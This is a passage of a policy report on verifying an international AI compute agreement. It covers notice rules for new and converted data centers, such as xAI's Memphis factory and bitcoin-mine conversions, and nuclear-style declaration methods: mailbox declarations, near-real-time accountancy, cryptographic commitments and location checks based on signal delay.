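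Adding phases together would not help with sites in different towns, such as the scattered groups of 5,000 chips that Scher and Thiergart warn about. In their example of 20 such sites, each needs about 6 MW, so under a 10 MW threshold a state could build all 20 without giving notice. A 5 MW threshold would cover them, but Scher and Thiergart say it could also cover hundreds or thousands of data centers, including some that run classified government networks.

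### Notice of commercial and secret plans

Companies have good reasons to keep a site confidential until they have secured the land and power. Publication can also attract local opposition, which the Uptime Institute lists among the growing obstacles to large projects. McIver and Warner both want publication because their bills are meant to inform the public. A verification body doesn't need to inform the public, so an AI agreement could let states file notices confidentially.

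The EU regulation is a better model here. The Commission and the host country can see each site's report, but the public sees only national and EU totals. Even so, confidentiality has been one of the main difficulties with the reports, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*. The difficulty would be greater in an agreement between the United States and China, because each government would expect to see the other's notices. Developers would have to accept that a foreign government knew their plans, though they already announce many of the largest ones.

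Even if developers could file declarations confidentially, the law would still need to override the nondisclosure agreements they often ask landowners, electricity companies and local officials to sign. Warner's bill would make these agreements unenforceable where they prevent a required disclosure, and would let officials request the same information from electricity and water companies. Each party to an AI agreement would need a similar law, because electricity companies' records are one of the few independent checks on what developers report.

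Fines may be too small to make a developer report on time. Under Warner's bill, an operator that knowingly failed to report would pay up to $100,000 a day, or up to $18 million over 180 days. Eastbank's 100,000 H100s would have cost about $3.1 billion at 2025 prices, so the fine for 180 days would be less than 1 per cent of the chips' cost. A government that wanted its companies to report on time could instead refuse them permits or a power connection until they did.

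Warner's bill exempts data centers that the federal government owns and operates exclusively for itself, including those of the intelligence agencies. That is normal in a domestic law about water and electricity, but in an AI agreement the same exemption would omit the sites other governments most want to know about. A state could also exempt a new project by taking ownership of it. The agreement would therefore have to require states to declare at least the location and planned power of government sites, even if it limited what inspectors could see inside.

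## Cryptocurrency mines and factories turned into AI data centers

An owner who puts AI chips in an existing building may never break ground, so a notice rule based on groundbreaking could miss the project. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed 100,000 H100 chips in a former Memphis factory in 122 days, and several bitcoin miners are replacing their machines with AI chips. Requiring notice of a change of use would cover most of these conversions. A standing list of sites with large power connections would help inspectors find unreported ones, though it would also include many factories that never convert.

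### Why developers want old industrial sites

A new data center usually takes 18 months or more to build, not counting the wait for a grid connection, according to Core Scientific's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report of an American bitcoin-mining company. Transformers, generators and cooling equipment can take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Electricity companies increasingly demand large deposits and minimum payments before they reserve power, partly to discourage developers from hoarding it.

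An old industrial site can shorten the wait because it comes with land, buildings and often a grid connection. Bitcoin mines are especially attractive because they use as much power as a large data center. In Fortune's *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific gives an AI roadmap* (2025), one interviewee called the miners the only place to get "power and size".

Core Scientific had about 1.4 GW of grid capacity at ten sites at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.1 million H100s, and it intends to convert all of it to AI within three years. It names six other miners that have signed contracts to convert sites for AI customers, including Galaxy and IREN. Galaxy has approval for 800 MW at its Helios campus in West Texas, according to The Block's *Galaxy delivers 133 MW of critical IT load to CoreWeave* (2026). IREN earned $70.5 million from AI and $66.7 million from bitcoin in the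 quarter to June 2026, after earning more than three times as much from bitcoin as from AI in the previous quarter.

### xAI's factory in Memphis

xAI leased a vacant factory that had belonged to the appliance maker Electrolux and named its new data center Colossus. The site launched in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s, which took only 19 days to deploy, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*. The figure of 122 days for the whole build also appears in Kennedy, in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, a tour of the site sponsored by Supermicro, one of its suppliers. Other large training clusters took around 15 months, according to an estimate in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

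The 122 days cover only construction. If they ended at the launch, work began in May 2024, and xAI must have chosen the factory and started negotiating for power before then. The time from decision to operation was therefore longer than 122 days, though local officials and business leaders helped shorten it. Converge Digest's *xAI activates Project Colossus in Memphis with 100K H100 GPUs* credits the Greater Memphis Chamber with speeding up approvals.

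The table combines the construction dates with evidence about power from the Federation of American Scientists.

| Date | What happened or what images showed |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | A satellite image shows the site before the conversion |
| May 2024 | Construction begins, counting back 122 days from the launch |
| July 2024 | The local electricity company marks an 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one on the April 2023 image |
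| September 2024 | xAI launches the site with 100,000 H100s |
| About December 2024 | The total reaches about 200,000 chips after another 92 days |
| By April 2025 | Aerial photographs show 35 gas turbines, although xAI had permits for only 15 |
| May 2025 | The grid supplies 150 MW, and xAI has requested another 150 MW |
| October 2025 | A satellite image shows three substations, 12 turbines and rows of cooling equipment |

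The factory came with an 8 MW substation, which could have supported about 6,000 H100s. At about 1.3 kW per chip, 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW. At the same rate, 200,000 chips would need 260 MW, well above the 150 MW that the grid was supplying in May 2025. The gas turbines probably supplied much of the difference. xAI began dismantling the extra turbines after public complaints, and by July 2025 it had approval for 15 permanent ones.

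Satellite images were much less useful here than at the Ajman site. The factory already had a roof, so there were no new foundations to photograph, and the visible changes were mostly to the power and cooling equipment outside. Epoch AI estimated from the cooling equipment that the site could use between 200 and 500 MW. That range includes the planned 300 MW, but it corresponds to anywhere from 154,000 to 385,000 H100s.

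The July 2024 map also shows how easily observers can miss a conversion. The electricity company knew about the project and used the old image only as a background for its plans. But an outsider relying on that image two months before the launch would have seen the site as it was more than a year before construction began.

### What Core Scientific kept and what it rebuilt

Core Scientific's customer is CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips. In February 2024 CoreWeave signed a contract for 16 MW at a site in Austin, and in June it agreed to take another 200 MW elsewhere. By early 2025 it had increased the total to about 590 MW. Core Scientific says it had delivered about 350 MW of power by early March 2026 and expected to complete the rest by early 2027. CoreWeave also tried to buy Core Scientific in 2025, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer.

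Core Scientific's largest site is at Denton, Texas, with 394 MW of grid capacity. MarketBeat describes Denton and Marble, North Carolina, as expansions of existing sites, while the CoreWeave projects in Oklahoma and Georgia are new campuses. Core Scientific's total capacity therefore overstates how much AI computing will go into old mining halls.

| Part of the site | What a miner can reuse | What AI chips usually require |
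|---|---|---|
| Power | The grid connection and substation | Backup power and new distribution equipment |
| Cooling | Some air cooling, for less dense hardware | Liquid cooling for the densest racks |
| Network | The fibre connection to the outside | Fast links between the chips |
| Building | Land, roads and sometimes the shell | Stronger or rearranged halls |

Core Scientific says that AI racks, the cabinets that hold servers, increasingly need 50 kW or more, and some need over 100 kW, compared with 5 to 15 kW in an ordinary data center. Backup power also matters more for AI than for mining, because an interruption can stop a training run on thousands of chips. A miner can switch off when electricity is expensive and lose only the bitcoin it would have earned.

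Rebuilding involves a lot of demolition. Core Scientific had to correct its accounts because it had overstated the value of mining property after committing to demolish it. The error had reached $124.7 million by September 2025, according to its *Form 10-Q/A*.

Helios is a clearer example of how long a conversion takes and what it involves. It opened as a bitcoin mine in May 2022, and CoreWeave signed a lease for the first phase of its conversion in March 2025, according to Baxtel's *Galaxy*. Data Center Dynamics' *Galaxy Digital pivots from crypto to AI, signs 200MW deal with CoreWeave* reported that Galaxy had to remove mining hardware. The new halls use liquid cooling with a chiller plant. Galaxy completed the first phase by early July 2026, with 133 MW for the computers and about 200 MW in total.

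The conversion took about as long as building a new AI cluster, and it was expensive. The project had a $1.4 billion loan and $350 million from Galaxy, according to Milbank (2025), the law firm that advised on the loan. If Galaxy used all of it for the first phase, the cost was about $13 million per megawatt of computing power. Pilz and Heim's 2023 estimate for a new data center works out at $5 million to $10 million per megawatt. The Helios figure includes some expansion, but the main attraction seems to have been the power connection rather than a cheap building.

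Less dense hardware can make conversion simpler. IREN (2026) announced a contract in May 2026 to install air-cooled Nvidia chips in 60 MW of its existing data centers at Childress, Texas, from early 2027. At its Prince George site in Canada, IREN was replacing mining machines with AI chips in 2025, adding backup power and building a small liquid-cooled facility. Satellite images of an air-cooled conversion might show little more than trucks and some new equipment outside.

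### Why mining chips cannot train AI models

A bitcoin-mining chip repeats one calculation, called SHA-256, which combines a summary of recent transactions with a trial number and produces a 256-bit result. If the result is low enough, the miner earns bitcoin. Otherwise, the chip tries another number.

This calculation is built into a mining chip's circuits, so the owner cannot reprogram the chip for other work. Training an AI model mostly requires multiplying large tables of numbers, storing the results and passing them between chips. A mining chip lacks the circuits, memory and fast links for this. Core Scientific had about 151,400 mining machines at the end of 2025, and none of them would belong on a register of AI chips.

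Some other cryptocurrencies can be mined on ordinary graphics processors. Ethereum miners used them until 2022, and CoreWeave began as an Ethereum miner. An agreement should therefore define AI chips by what they can do, regardless of how their owners currently use them.

Bitcoin miners have to buy new chips to convert a mine into an AI data center, so a chip transfer notice would reveal the conversion even if nobody reported the building work. Electricity records would be less reliable, because a site's total use might hardly change. A 130 MW mine uses as much power as the hypothetical Eastbank site, and Core Scientific plans to keep mining during conversion where it has to meet existing power commitments. A mine is more likely than an AI data center to switch off when electricity prices rise, but an inspector might need months of readings to notice the difference.

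### Which event should make the notice due

The "definitive steps" in McIver's bill need some adjustment for conversions. A miner may have signed its land and power contracts years before it considered AI, so the notice period can't start from those dates. The agreement should require notice within 14 days of the first binding commitment to put AI chips in an existing building. This could be a lease with an AI company, an order for suitable cooling equipment or a decision to demolish mining halls for conversion.

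Company accounts can help to date that commitment. Core Scientific should have reduced the recorded value of its mining property in the period when it committed to demolition, which would have left a dated record. But its errors affected accounts from as early as the second quarter of 2024, and it did not correct them until March 2026. Inspectors would therefore also need contracts and equipment orders.

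The next table compares how much warning each rule would have given before the chips were running. The Colossus figures are based on the assumptions that xAI made its commitment by the start of construction and that workers installed the chips as they arrived. The standing list covers sites with power connections above 10 MW.

| Trigger | Colossus | Helios, first phase | 60 MW at Childress |
|---|---|---|---|
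| Groundbreaking | None, unless the new substation counts | Depends on whether the expansion counts | Probably none |
| Change of use, within 14 days | At least 3.5 months | About 15 months | At least 7 months |
| Chip delivery, 14 days before | About 5 weeks | At least 2 weeks | At least 2 weeks |
| Standing list | Not listed before the conversion | Listed since the mine opened in 2022 | Listed before the AI contract |

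A change-of-use notice gives the most useful warning because it includes both the site and its planned use. It would also have worked better at Colossus than the fixed deadline in Warner's bill, which is 180 days before opening. That deadline would have fallen 58 days before construction began, possibly before xAI had chosen the factory.

Notice of chip deliveries is a good safeguard if an owner hides the change of use, but it has to come before the chips arrive. At Colossus, workers installed an average of about 5,300 chips a day. If the first notice had been due 14 days after delivery, up to 74,000 chips could have been in place before the US government had to report any of them.

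The change-of-use rule should apply to part of a site as well as the whole. The 60 MW at Childress is less than a tenth of the site's 650 MW of data centers in 2025, but it could support about 46,000 H100s. If the register described the whole site as a bitcoin mine until most of it had been converted, it could omit a very large AI cluster for years. Each later expansion of the AI section by more than an agreed amount should require another notice.

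### A standing list and the sites that never convert

Electricity companies know which customers have large connections, so they could compile most of a standing list of these sites. Each entry would give the location, maximum power, owner and current use. An inspector who suspected an undeclared conversion would then have a limited number of places to check.

The Memphis factory would not have been on this list at first, because its 8 MW connection was below the threshold. The list therefore has to include requests for larger connections and plans for on-site generators. It should also keep vacant factories listed until their owners give up the power connection, since developers look for these buildings.

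A 2025 Texas law requires sites that use more than 75 MW to disclose duplicate requests for grid connections, according to Core Scientific's annual report. This would help a verification body identify developers that request power in several places but plan to build in only one. The law also requires equipment for disconnecting sites remotely, but only at sites that join the grid after 2025. A mine with an older connection could convert to an AI data center without having to install this equipment, much as it could avoid a rule triggered by groundbreaking.

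A 75 MW threshold would be too high for an AI agreement because three of Core Scientific's ten listed grid connections are smaller than that, and those three together could power about 81,000 H100s. A 10 MW threshold would include all ten.

The lower threshold would also bring in many steelworks, chemical plants and other factories. Suppose a country has 3,000 sites on its list and 30 become AI data centers in a year. Reports from the other 2,970 owners would only help inspectors rule their sites out. Asking each of those owners to provide floor plans and accept quarterly inspections would be hard to justify.

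The burden would be small if electricity companies supplied the power figures and owners only confirmed once a year that their sites' use had not changed. Core Scientific, with 325 employees, would have ten sites to confirm. Ordinary factories would need no inspection unless there was other evidence of AI chips, such as a chip delivery or a large order for cooling equipment.

Secrecy could be a bigger problem than paperwork, because a complete list of large electricity users might include arms factories and military bases. As with government data centers, an agreement could require only the location and maximum power of these sites, listed under a general heading such as "other industry".

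Bitcoin mines deserve more attention than other factories because their owners already have the electrical power and may have buildings that need little work to convert. An occasional visit at short notice would be a reasonable burden. Inspectors could walk through the halls and open a sample of the machines to check that none contained AI chips, and would not need to record every machine.

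## Electronic and near-real-time declaration systems

The IAEA and the OPCW both accept declarations online, although about 40 per cent of the yearly chemical declarations filed by April 2026 still arrived some other way. Online filing delivers declarations faster but does not make yearly reports more frequent. Two methods from nuclear plants come closer to continuous reporting, and combined with data-center inventory software, they could keep a chip register no more than a day out of date. But the register would still omit any chip that its operator did not report.

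### Filing online at the OPCW and the IAEA

States traditionally send classified chemical declarations to The Hague by diplomatic pouch. OPCW (2014) warned that the resulting delays could make states miss deadlines and could hold up inspection planning. The OPCW began work on a secure online channel in 2012 and opened it in July 2014.

By 21 April 2026, 69 states had registered for this channel, and 42 of the 72 declarations received for 2025 had come through it, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026). The other 30 presumably came by pouch. The OPCW also sends documents to states through the channel, and in 2025 it told 44 states this way about chemical transfers that the exporter and importer had reported differently.

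States can prepare their declarations with separate software. For 2019, 38 states used the OPCW's older program and five used its replacement, released in February 2020.

Before the IAEA launched its State Declarations Portal in 2017, states filed safeguards declarations by mail, fax, email or in person, according to Daily Energy Insider's *IAEA announces web-based system for safeguards declarations*. By the end of June 2025, 127 states had joined the portal, about two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. They can use it to submit accounting reports, Additional Protocol declarations and design information. Some information still arrives on paper, and the IAEA recently introduced software that reads these pages so its staff have less to type.

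Online filing has not solved the problem of late declarations. More than a fifth of the chemical declarations for 2024 were late, a decade after the OPCW opened its secure online channel, and most of the delays were too long for slow diplomatic mail to explain.

An AI agreement would need electronic filing from the start because the registers would be so large. At 50 serial numbers a page, the list for the hypothetical Eastbank site's 100,000 chips would run to 2,000 pages.

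### Mailbox declarations

In a mailbox declaration, an operator commits to a record before knowing whether inspectors will come to check it. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, describe how this would work at a uranium enrichment plant. Each day the operator enters details of the plant's uranium cylinders into a tamper-resistant computer, the mailbox. The operator also agrees to keep each cylinder on site for a set time. Inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice, open the mailbox and compare the entries with the cylinders.

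A mailbox prevents an operator from correcting a false record just before an expected inspection, because the record is already locked in when the inspectors announce their visit. Some fuel plants had used the method for about two decades by 2006. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes an IAEA test of the method at a plant that makes reactor fuel.

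With longer holding times, the IAEA can inspect less often. For a 50 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, Boyer and colleagues propose 6 inspections a year with a 32-day hold, 10 with a 20-day hold, 14 with a 14-day hold or 18 with an 11-day hold. They consider 10 to 14 inspections the best compromise, because operators dislike long holds and the IAEA dislikes frequent trips.

They also consider an operator who secretly enriches extra uranium. In their example, producing enough for concern takes 19 days, and the operator can choose from 351 days in the year. With 13 random inspections, the chance that at least one falls during the secret work is:

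1 − (1 − 19 ÷ 351)¹³ ≈ 51 per cent

If the operator worked more slowly, the secret production would last longer and inspectors would be more likely to arrive during it.

Every evening, Eastbank's owner could enter the serial numbers of all chips on site. New chips could go into service immediately, since they normally stay in the hall for years and inspectors can check them there. Only departing chips would need a holding time, which could be the 14 days' notice in the 2025 draft agreement.

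How well random inspections work depends on how long a violation lasts. Suppose Eastbank's owner brings in 5,000 unlisted H100s for a forbidden training run, then removes them. The table is based on the assumptions that there are 12 random inspections a year, the chips run at half their maximum speed, and inspectors recognise the extra chips if they arrive before the owner removes them.

| Training limit, in operations | Time needed to reach it | Chance of an inspection during the run |
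|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 56 hours | 7% |
| 10²⁵ | 23 days | 55% |
| 10²⁶ | 234 days | Over 99% |

Monthly random inspections would therefore suit an agreement with a high limit. Under the draft's limit of 10²⁴, the run would usually be over before inspectors arrived, so they would also need cameras or delivery records. Boyer and colleagues likewise combine their mailbox with video surveillance, partly to detect an operator who removes undeclared cylinders after an inspection is announced but before inspectors arrive.

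### Near-real-time accountancy

Inspectors cannot count the dissolved plutonium in a reprocessing plant, so they calculate a balance:

material at the start + receipts − shipments − material at the end = material unaccounted for

The material balance is rarely zero because every measurement has some error. *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure* (Gupta, 1983) describes a model plant handling 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. If its measurements of incoming plutonium were consistently wrong by 1 per cent, the yearly balance would be wrong by 100 kg, compared with the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

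Near-real-time accountancy means calculating the balance every day or every few days while the plant keeps running. Suppose the model plant's tanks hold 525 kg in the morning. The plant receives and ships 50 kg that day, but someone also removes 3 kg, leaving 522 kg in the evening. The likely measurement error in one day's balance is about 3 kg, so the gap could be due to chance. After ten such days the total gap is 30 kg, several times the likely error, so inspectors have a reason to investigate.

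In the workshop's simplified simulations, the most successful statistical test detected a loss of 30 kg over 10 to 30 days more than 95 per cent of the time. When the same loss was spread over 40 to 200 days, the detection rate was about 25 per cent with daily balances and 78 per cent with ten-day balances. More frequent checks can therefore reveal a sudden loss sooner but be worse at revealing a gradual one. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* similarly concludes that inspectors cannot have both the most sensitive and the earliest detection.

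The method took more than a decade to put into practice. Researchers began studying it at Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant in 1978, and the IAEA introduced it there in 1991, according to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009). *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1* (Richet, 2014) gives the year of introduction as 2000, perhaps counting a later version. Inspectors found the early software hard to use, and the operator lacked reliable figures for its own measurement errors. It was also hard to establish how much plutonium was in the pipes and pumps at the time of the balance.

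Ehinger and Johnson add that installing data lines in a finished plant is nearly impossible. A data center already has plenty of cabling, but a verification body would probably want to install some equipment of its own, and early notice of a new site would let it do so before the hall fills with servers.

### A daily balance for chips

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because people can count them and each one has a serial number. Nvidia's management software can read the serial numbers of chips that are running, and data-center inventory software can record which server and rack each one is in. An operator could use these tools to list its chips every night with little extra work.

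Cloud companies keep records of chip types, hardware configurations and chip-hours for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates monitoring based on these records as ready to use now. The main gap is that each company's records cover only its own cloud, so they omit chips that other companies run on their own premises.

An automatic count has errors too, because it misses chips that are offline, which might be 500 or so at Eastbank on an ordinary day. If somebody removed 50 chips every night, the first night's loss would be hard to notice. After 30 nights, about 2,000 chips would not respond, including the 1,500 that had been removed.

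Because chips have serial numbers, inspectors can investigate individual missing chips without waiting for the total to look suspicious. The agreement could require the operator to account for any chip that has not responded for seven days, by showing it to an inspector or producing a repair record. Inspectors would then learn of the first 50 missing chips after a week. Plutonium inspectors cannot do this because they cannot identify individual grams.

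The verification body could receive only each site's total every day and the serial numbers every 90 days, while the full daily lists stay at the site. The operator would then have to prove that nobody had rewritten those lists, and could use a cryptographic commitment to do so.

### How a cryptographic commitment works

A cryptographic commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The operator fixes the contents now and reveals them later, and the verification body can check that they have not changed. The steps at Eastbank would be:

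1. The operator saves the day's chip list as a file and adds a long random number.
2. Software runs the file through a hash function, such as the SHA-256 calculation used in bitcoin mining. The result is a short string of characters, often called a fingerprint.
3. The operator sends only the fingerprint to the verification body, which records the time.
4. When inspectors want to see that day's list, the operator gives them the file, including the random number.
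5. The inspectors run the same calculation. If the result matches the stored fingerprint, the file is the one the operator committed to.

Changing even one serial number would produce a different fingerprint, and nobody can practically work backwards from the fingerprint to the list. The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the operator committed to a chip count between zero and one million, a computer could find the count almost instantly by trying every possibility.

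The verification body should accept only one fingerprint per site per day. Otherwise an operator could send two, one for an accurate list and one for a false list, and later reveal whichever list was more convenient. The agreement should also let the parties replace the hash function, because a serious weakness in it could let someone prepare two lists with the same fingerprint.

Commitments would help inspectors tell a stale declaration from a false one. An inspector who visited Eastbank in June and suspected that some of its chips had already been there in December could ask for the December file. The owner might have lied in that file, but could not change it later to fit new evidence, such as a supplier's delivery papers.

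The operator could also reveal only part of a list. Software can make a fingerprint for each chip's entry, combine the fingerprints in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until a single fingerprint covers the whole list, a structure called a Merkle tree. To prove that one chip is on a list of 100,000, the operator would reveal that chip's entry and 17 fingerprints, without identifying any other chip.

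Inspectors can find unlisted chips by checking a sample from the hall against the list, but they should also choose entries from the list and ask to see those chips. Otherwise an owner could list the serial numbers of chips hidden elsewhere, then bring those chips in whenever they were useful.

### Checking location by signal delay

A chip's replies over the internet can also help to show where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside the chip and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so for a reply that takes 6 milliseconds:

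6 ÷ 2 × 200 = 600 km

The chip is therefore at most 600 km away, or 900 km if the signal travelled at the full speed of light. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, but not in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away. Measurements from several servers narrow the area further.

An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer than it is. The main weakness is that someone could extract the chip's key and use another machine in a permitted country to reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart therefore expected in 2024 that location checks would need chips with better protection against tampering.

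In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that customers can install to monitor their chips. It was also developing a location check based on signal delay, starting with the generation of chips that includes the B200. This suggests that the basic method was close to ready for cooperative customers in 2026, although the American chip industry's association was still calling the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act untested. The method was not ready for a government willing to open chips and extract their keys. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as the IAEA's methods do, rather than impossible. For location checks, inspectors could examine a sample of chips for signs that someone had opened them.

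A location check shows only the approximate area of a chip that replies. It could not detect chips moving between Eastbank and Westbank if the two sites were in the same city. It also cannot confirm that every chip is on the register, because an unlisted chip can stay disconnected from the internet or run without the software.

Manufacturers' sales records would make the checks more useful. If a company had sold 100,000 chips to a country and only 90,000 had ever responded to a check, the verification body could ask about the other 10,000. This would work only for chips that support the check, so older chips would need an added security device or a physical count.

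### The case against live reporting

Electronic systems transmit false data as quickly as true data. An operator that leaves one data hall out of its inventory software can send a punctual, detailed but incomplete list every day. A verification body that receives constant updates might also be less inclined to send inspectors.

Comparing several independent records makes falsification harder. At a small German reprocessing plant that closed in 1990, inspectors copied readings from paper recorders on 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson note that an operator would have found it very difficult to falsify many of these records consistently by hand. Data centers keep digital records of chips, power and cooling, so a single program might alter them all together. At least one record should therefore come from outside the operator's control, such as the electricity company's meter.

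A live inventory would also be valuable to spies because it would show where each company's newest chips were going. Baker and colleagues recommend technologies that protect confidentiality during verification. Commitments are a good example, since a thief who copied the verification body's daily fingerprints would learn almost nothing from them.

Some states will probably refuse continuous reporting even with this protection. Nuclear operators have often withheld information about their processes as commercially secret. Ehinger and Johnson recommend storing sensitive design documents at the plant under joint control, so that inspectors can consult them without taking copies away. A sealed computer at each data center could hold the full chip lists in the same way. But inspectors would lose access to the lists if the state stopped letting them in, as Iran has done at its bombed nuclear sites.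 The agreement should therefore still require a full register at fixed intervals.

Frequent reports would also produce frequent disputes. If Eastbank's technicians replaced 25 chips a day and recorded one replacement in 20 incorrectly, they would make about 450 errors a year. With a quarterly register, the operator could find and correct many of these errors before anyone else saw it.

A one-week correction period would prevent most arguments over clerical mistakes, as long as the original entries stayed on file. Corrections made after inspectors announced a visit should not count, because they would defeat the purpose of the mailbox.

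Technical faults would cause alarms too. The IAEA reports that its cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems work more than 99.9 per cent of the time they are used. At exactly 99.9 per cent, 1,000 data centers that reported daily would produce one failed report a day on average. If each daily statistical test also had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the same sites would produce about ten false alarms a day. The verification body would have to raise the threshold for each test or wait for a pattern over several days, and either choice would lose some of the speed that daily reporting was meant to provide.
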